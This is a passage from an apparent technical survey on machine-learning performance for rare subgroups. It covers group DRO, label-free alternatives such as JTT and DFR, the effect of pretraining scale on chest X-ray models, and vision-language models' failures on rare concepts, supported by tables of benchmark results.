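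Errors in the records can make networks do badly even on a common group, and collecting more data would not correct those errors. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained networks on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays. Among the major scanner makes, the networks did worst on images from Fujifilm, the most common make, with 38% of the data. They scored 6% lower on these images than on those from the best make. The likely reason is that some original Fujifilm images had the wrong tag in their files, so the selection procedure picked poorer versions of them.

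### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss over all examples with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over parameters: max over groups of (average loss in the group)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical version for deep networks. It keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. In the form that Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, build on, each training step goes as follows:

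1. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it and calculate the loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on this example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose a common group has a loss of 0.1 and a rare one has a loss of 2.0. Both start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.5, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect easy to see. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.28 and 0.72. If the losses stayed the same, a second round would make them 0.13 and 0.87. In practice, the rare group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop shifting once the losses are equal.

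The method does little for a network that fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and the weights hardly matter. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. These are the test accuracies, with the overall figure first and the worst group second:

| Data | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | Group DRO, near-perfect fit | Group DRO, stopped early |
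|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.0%, 66.4% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Early-stopped group DRO is 12 to 47 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on the worst group and 1 to 4 points less accurate overall. In 10,000 portraits with the same mix of groups as the training set, it corrects at least 40 mistakes on blond men but adds at least 340 on everyone else. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

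The gains came without new examples, so scarcity cannot have been the whole cause of these failures, but it still had some effect. With the strong penalty, the smallest bird group was 15.4 points less accurate on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. Training then aims for a lower loss in small groups, to allow for their larger gap.

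Label noise can also make group DRO less effective. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if one group has very noisy labels, the network either overfits to the noise or never reaches equal losses across groups. For example, if 20% of a group's labels are wrong at random, a two-class network that does not memorise the errors cannot get its average loss on that group below 0.50. Lowering any other group's loss below 0.50 then does not improve the group DRO objective, even if ordinary training could bring that loss down to 0.1.

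### Methods that need fewer group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which developers rarely have. Just Train Twice (JTT) instead trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. These should come mostly from the rare groups.

In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 83.8% on the bird pictures and from 47.7% to 81.5% on the portraits. Overall accuracy fell by 8 and 7 points, more than with group DRO. JTT still relied on group labels in the validation data, which developers use to choose settings such as the amount of extra weight. When Yang and colleagues removed those labels too, JTT reached only 71.2% on the birds, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. On the portraits it reached 48.3%, below the 57.6% for ordinary training.

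Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the feature extractor from ordinary training and retrains only the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Jo and colleagues tested a version that brought worst-group accuracy on the birds to 90.2% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged at 97.0%. The embedding must therefore have already contained the information needed to recognise waterbirds on land. The problem was that the last layer gave the background too much weight, rather than that the network had too few examples to learn what a waterbird looks like.

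Sohoni and colleagues use GEORGE's clusters in place of the missing group labels when they train a new network by group DRO. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on the birds and from 41.1% to 52.4% on the portraits, while overall accuracy fell by one to two points. With the true group labels, group DRO reached 90.7% and 85.9%, so the impure clusters produced less than half the gain that the true labels did.

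Better embeddings can close this gap. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the portraits using a network pretrained on a large image collection, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0%, but the same change lowered it on the bird images.

Reweighting cannot remove the noise in a group, but it can sometimes compensate for having few examples of it. In a simple example by Sohoni and colleagues, a linear classifier trained the ordinary way misclassifies almost every member of a rare subgroup as the subgroup's share of the data approaches zero, while one trained with group DRO classifies almost every member correctly.

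*ProME*, from August 2026, is a more recent attempt to train without group labels. It scores each training example by how much closer its embedding is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, then splits the training set in half by this score. Examples that contradict a shortcut should mostly fall in the low-scoring half. Training then penalises classifiers that do not work equally well in both halves. The method still needs group labels in the validation data for its last two steps, which retrain the last layer of several saved versions of the network and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% over four datasets, compared with 83.9% for the best competitor with the same access to labels.

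### Which subgroup problems the methods fixed

In the largest comparison of these methods, Yang and colleagues (2023) evaluated 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ordinary training, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for DFR. Results varied widely between datasets. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7% on the CheXpert X-rays but lowered it from 35.0% to 31.1% on NICO++, a set of photographs in which some combinations of object and setting are missing from training.

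To see which part of the network was responsible, they balanced the training data separately for the feature extractor and for the last layer. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points:

| Problem in the training data | Balancing the last layer | Balancing the feature extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut features | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Rare classes | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Rare attributes | 0.0 | +1.1 |
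| Attributes missing entirely | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The third row is the closest to a rare subgroup with no shortcut involved, and balancing helped little there. This fits the idea that such subgroups need more examples, but the evidence is weak because most of the published results are for methods without attribute labels, which can only balance the classes.

Yang and colleagues also found that developers can do fairly well without group labels if they choose the right moment to stop training. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower than with the ideal stopping point when training stopped at the peak of worst-class accuracy, and 15 points lower when it stopped at the peak of overall accuracy.

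Gains for the worst group often came with lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. At the imaginary skin clinic, 10,000 lesions include 50 unpigmented melanomas and 1,000 pink spots. If a new classifier flags 40 of the melanomas but also 200 of the pink spots, only one in six of these flags is correct. Doctors may well accept this, but they could not learn of it from worst-group accuracy alone.

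Newer methods have improved on these results, but by how much depends on the baseline. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) penalize the last layer during training for responding to differences between backgrounds within a class, and reward it for responding to differences between classes against the same background. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on the birds, compared with 78.6% for group DRO. However, group DRO reached 90.6% on the same data in the tests by Jo and colleagues, so most of that advantage may come from how the researchers set up group DRO. On the portraits, Park and colleagues report a smaller gain, from 89.0% to 91.4%.

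### When the few examples do not represent the group

All these methods rely on a rare group's training examples being representative of the group. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when those examples are unrepresentative. Among the blond men in the portraits, they kept only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%. Three other methods that use group labels lost between 29 and 35 points of worst-group accuracy.

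The experiment is deliberately harsh, but small samples naturally have such gaps. A clinic with 20 unpigmented melanomas in its training set may have none from the scalp. Giving those 20 more weight will not teach the network what unpigmented melanomas on the scalp look like, and it may make the network depend more on accidental features that the 20 share.

Jo and colleagues' own method shifts each embedding during training in the direction that raises the loss most, by at most ε/√n, where n is the size of the group. Smaller groups therefore get larger shifts. In the glasses test, the method had a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 59.8% for group DRO, but this was still 18 points below its own result on the original data.

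Group DRO's worst-group accuracy also fell on the bird pictures when the training examples of waterbirds on land were only ducks and similar waterfowl and the test examples were only seabirds. It was 91.7%, compared with 94.1% for the original examples with corrected labels. The dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, and before this error was corrected the original figure was 90.6%, so accuracy had seemed to rise.

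### Does pretraining on more data shorten the tail?

Developers now usually start from a network that has already trained on a large general dataset. The argument for using a larger dataset is that it contains more examples of rare subgroups. A type of image that occurs once in 100,000 appears about ten times in a million images and 10,000 times in a billion. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy consistently improved when they moved from networks pretrained on the usual ImageNet collection to networks pretrained on each of two successively larger collections.

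The opposing argument is that a larger dataset also contains more subgroups, and people use the model trained on it for more purposes. In Feldman's Zipf example, with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of new inputs come from subgroups with no training examples. If the training set grows to 5 million examples and the number of subgroups stays the same, even the rarest subgroup has about nine examples and almost none are missing. But if the number of subgroups also grows to 5 million, the share only falls to about 14%.

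Scale should therefore help most when the task stays fixed, as in medical imaging. Ilse and colleagues tested this by continuing the training of two existing chest X-ray networks on up to 3.5 million images from the Mayo Clinic. They then froze each network and trained a small classifier on its features, always with the same number of labelled images. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all possible thresholds. For MedImageInsight, which learned from images and doctors' reports together, the scores out of 100 included these:

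| Finding | Share of X-rays | Before | After 3.5 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 0.35% | 16.3 | 20.2 |
| Enlarged pulmonary artery | 0.61% | 28.3 | 32.1 |
| Rib fracture | 2.28% | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Enlarged heart | 10.23% | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue | 14.34% | 73.6 | 74.9 |

The average gain was 3.0 points over the 13 labels that apply to fewer than 3% of the X-rays, compared with 1.7 for the seven more common ones. A lack of examples of rare findings could explain this difference, but most of the common findings already had higher scores and so had less room to improve. The second network, RAD-DINO, learned from images alone and gained only 1.0 points on the rare labels and 0.6 on the common ones.

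The rarest finding still scored only 20.2. MedImageInsight's average score grew roughly as (number of images)^0.012. If that trend continued, raising the average by a tenth would take about 2,800 times as many images, or around 10 billion. Ilse and colleagues conclude that simply collecting more images is not effective, and recommend focusing on tasks with low scores or few examples. Some low scores may also come from noisy labels, which a language model extracted from the reports.

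Gaps between groups of patients remained after training on 3.5 million images. Scores were 3% lower for non-White patients, who were 13% of the test set, and 5% lower for the two youngest age groups, which had 7% and 9% of the data. But scores were also 5% lower for outpatients, who were not rare at 40%. Part of the gap for young patients and outpatients may come from the measure, because these groups are probably healthier and precision falls when a disease is less common. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people has a precision of 64% where one person in ten has the disease, but 46% where one in 20 does.

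Extra data from one hospital did not always improve results elsewhere. On a separate public set of X-rays, MedImageInsight's average score rose from 52.0 to 58.9, but RAD-DINO's fell from 60.2 to 57.7.

### Rare things in vision-language models

General models that answer questions about images handle a much wider range of inputs than an X-ray classifier, but they still perform poorly on rare things. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 tests by Liu and others in which 16 such models classified and described Western concepts well but did poorly with concepts from Asia and Africa. The paper also cites other work suggesting that models are worse at recognizing things that were rare or absent in pretraining.

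A model may answer a question about a rare insect wrongly because it did not recognise the insect, or because it recognised the insect but lacked the relevant fact. Vo and colleagues separate these causes by asking the model whether the picture shows the correct species, and then whether it shows each of three wrong ones. They count the insect as recognised only if the model answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the other three. If the model passes this test but still answers the original question wrongly, they repeat that question with the species named.

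Researchers tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. Some errors occurred because the model failed to recognise the subject, while others remained after it had recognised it. More pictures of a species might help with the first kind of error but not with a missing fact.

The distinction also allows remedies that need no retraining, such as naming the subject for the model or supplying the fact. Small classifiers applied to the model's internal state before it answers can predict which kind of failure is likely. Using these predictions to choose the remedy raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. That figure probably overstates the benefit for rare subjects, because the test also included pictures that the researchers had blurred or otherwise damaged until the model no longer recognised them, and one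 of the remedies was to repair the image.

In the compression study by Wu and colleagues, language models also did worse on obscure facts than on well-known ones, even before compression. Both studies used fairly small open models, so the gap may be narrower in the leading systems of late 2026.
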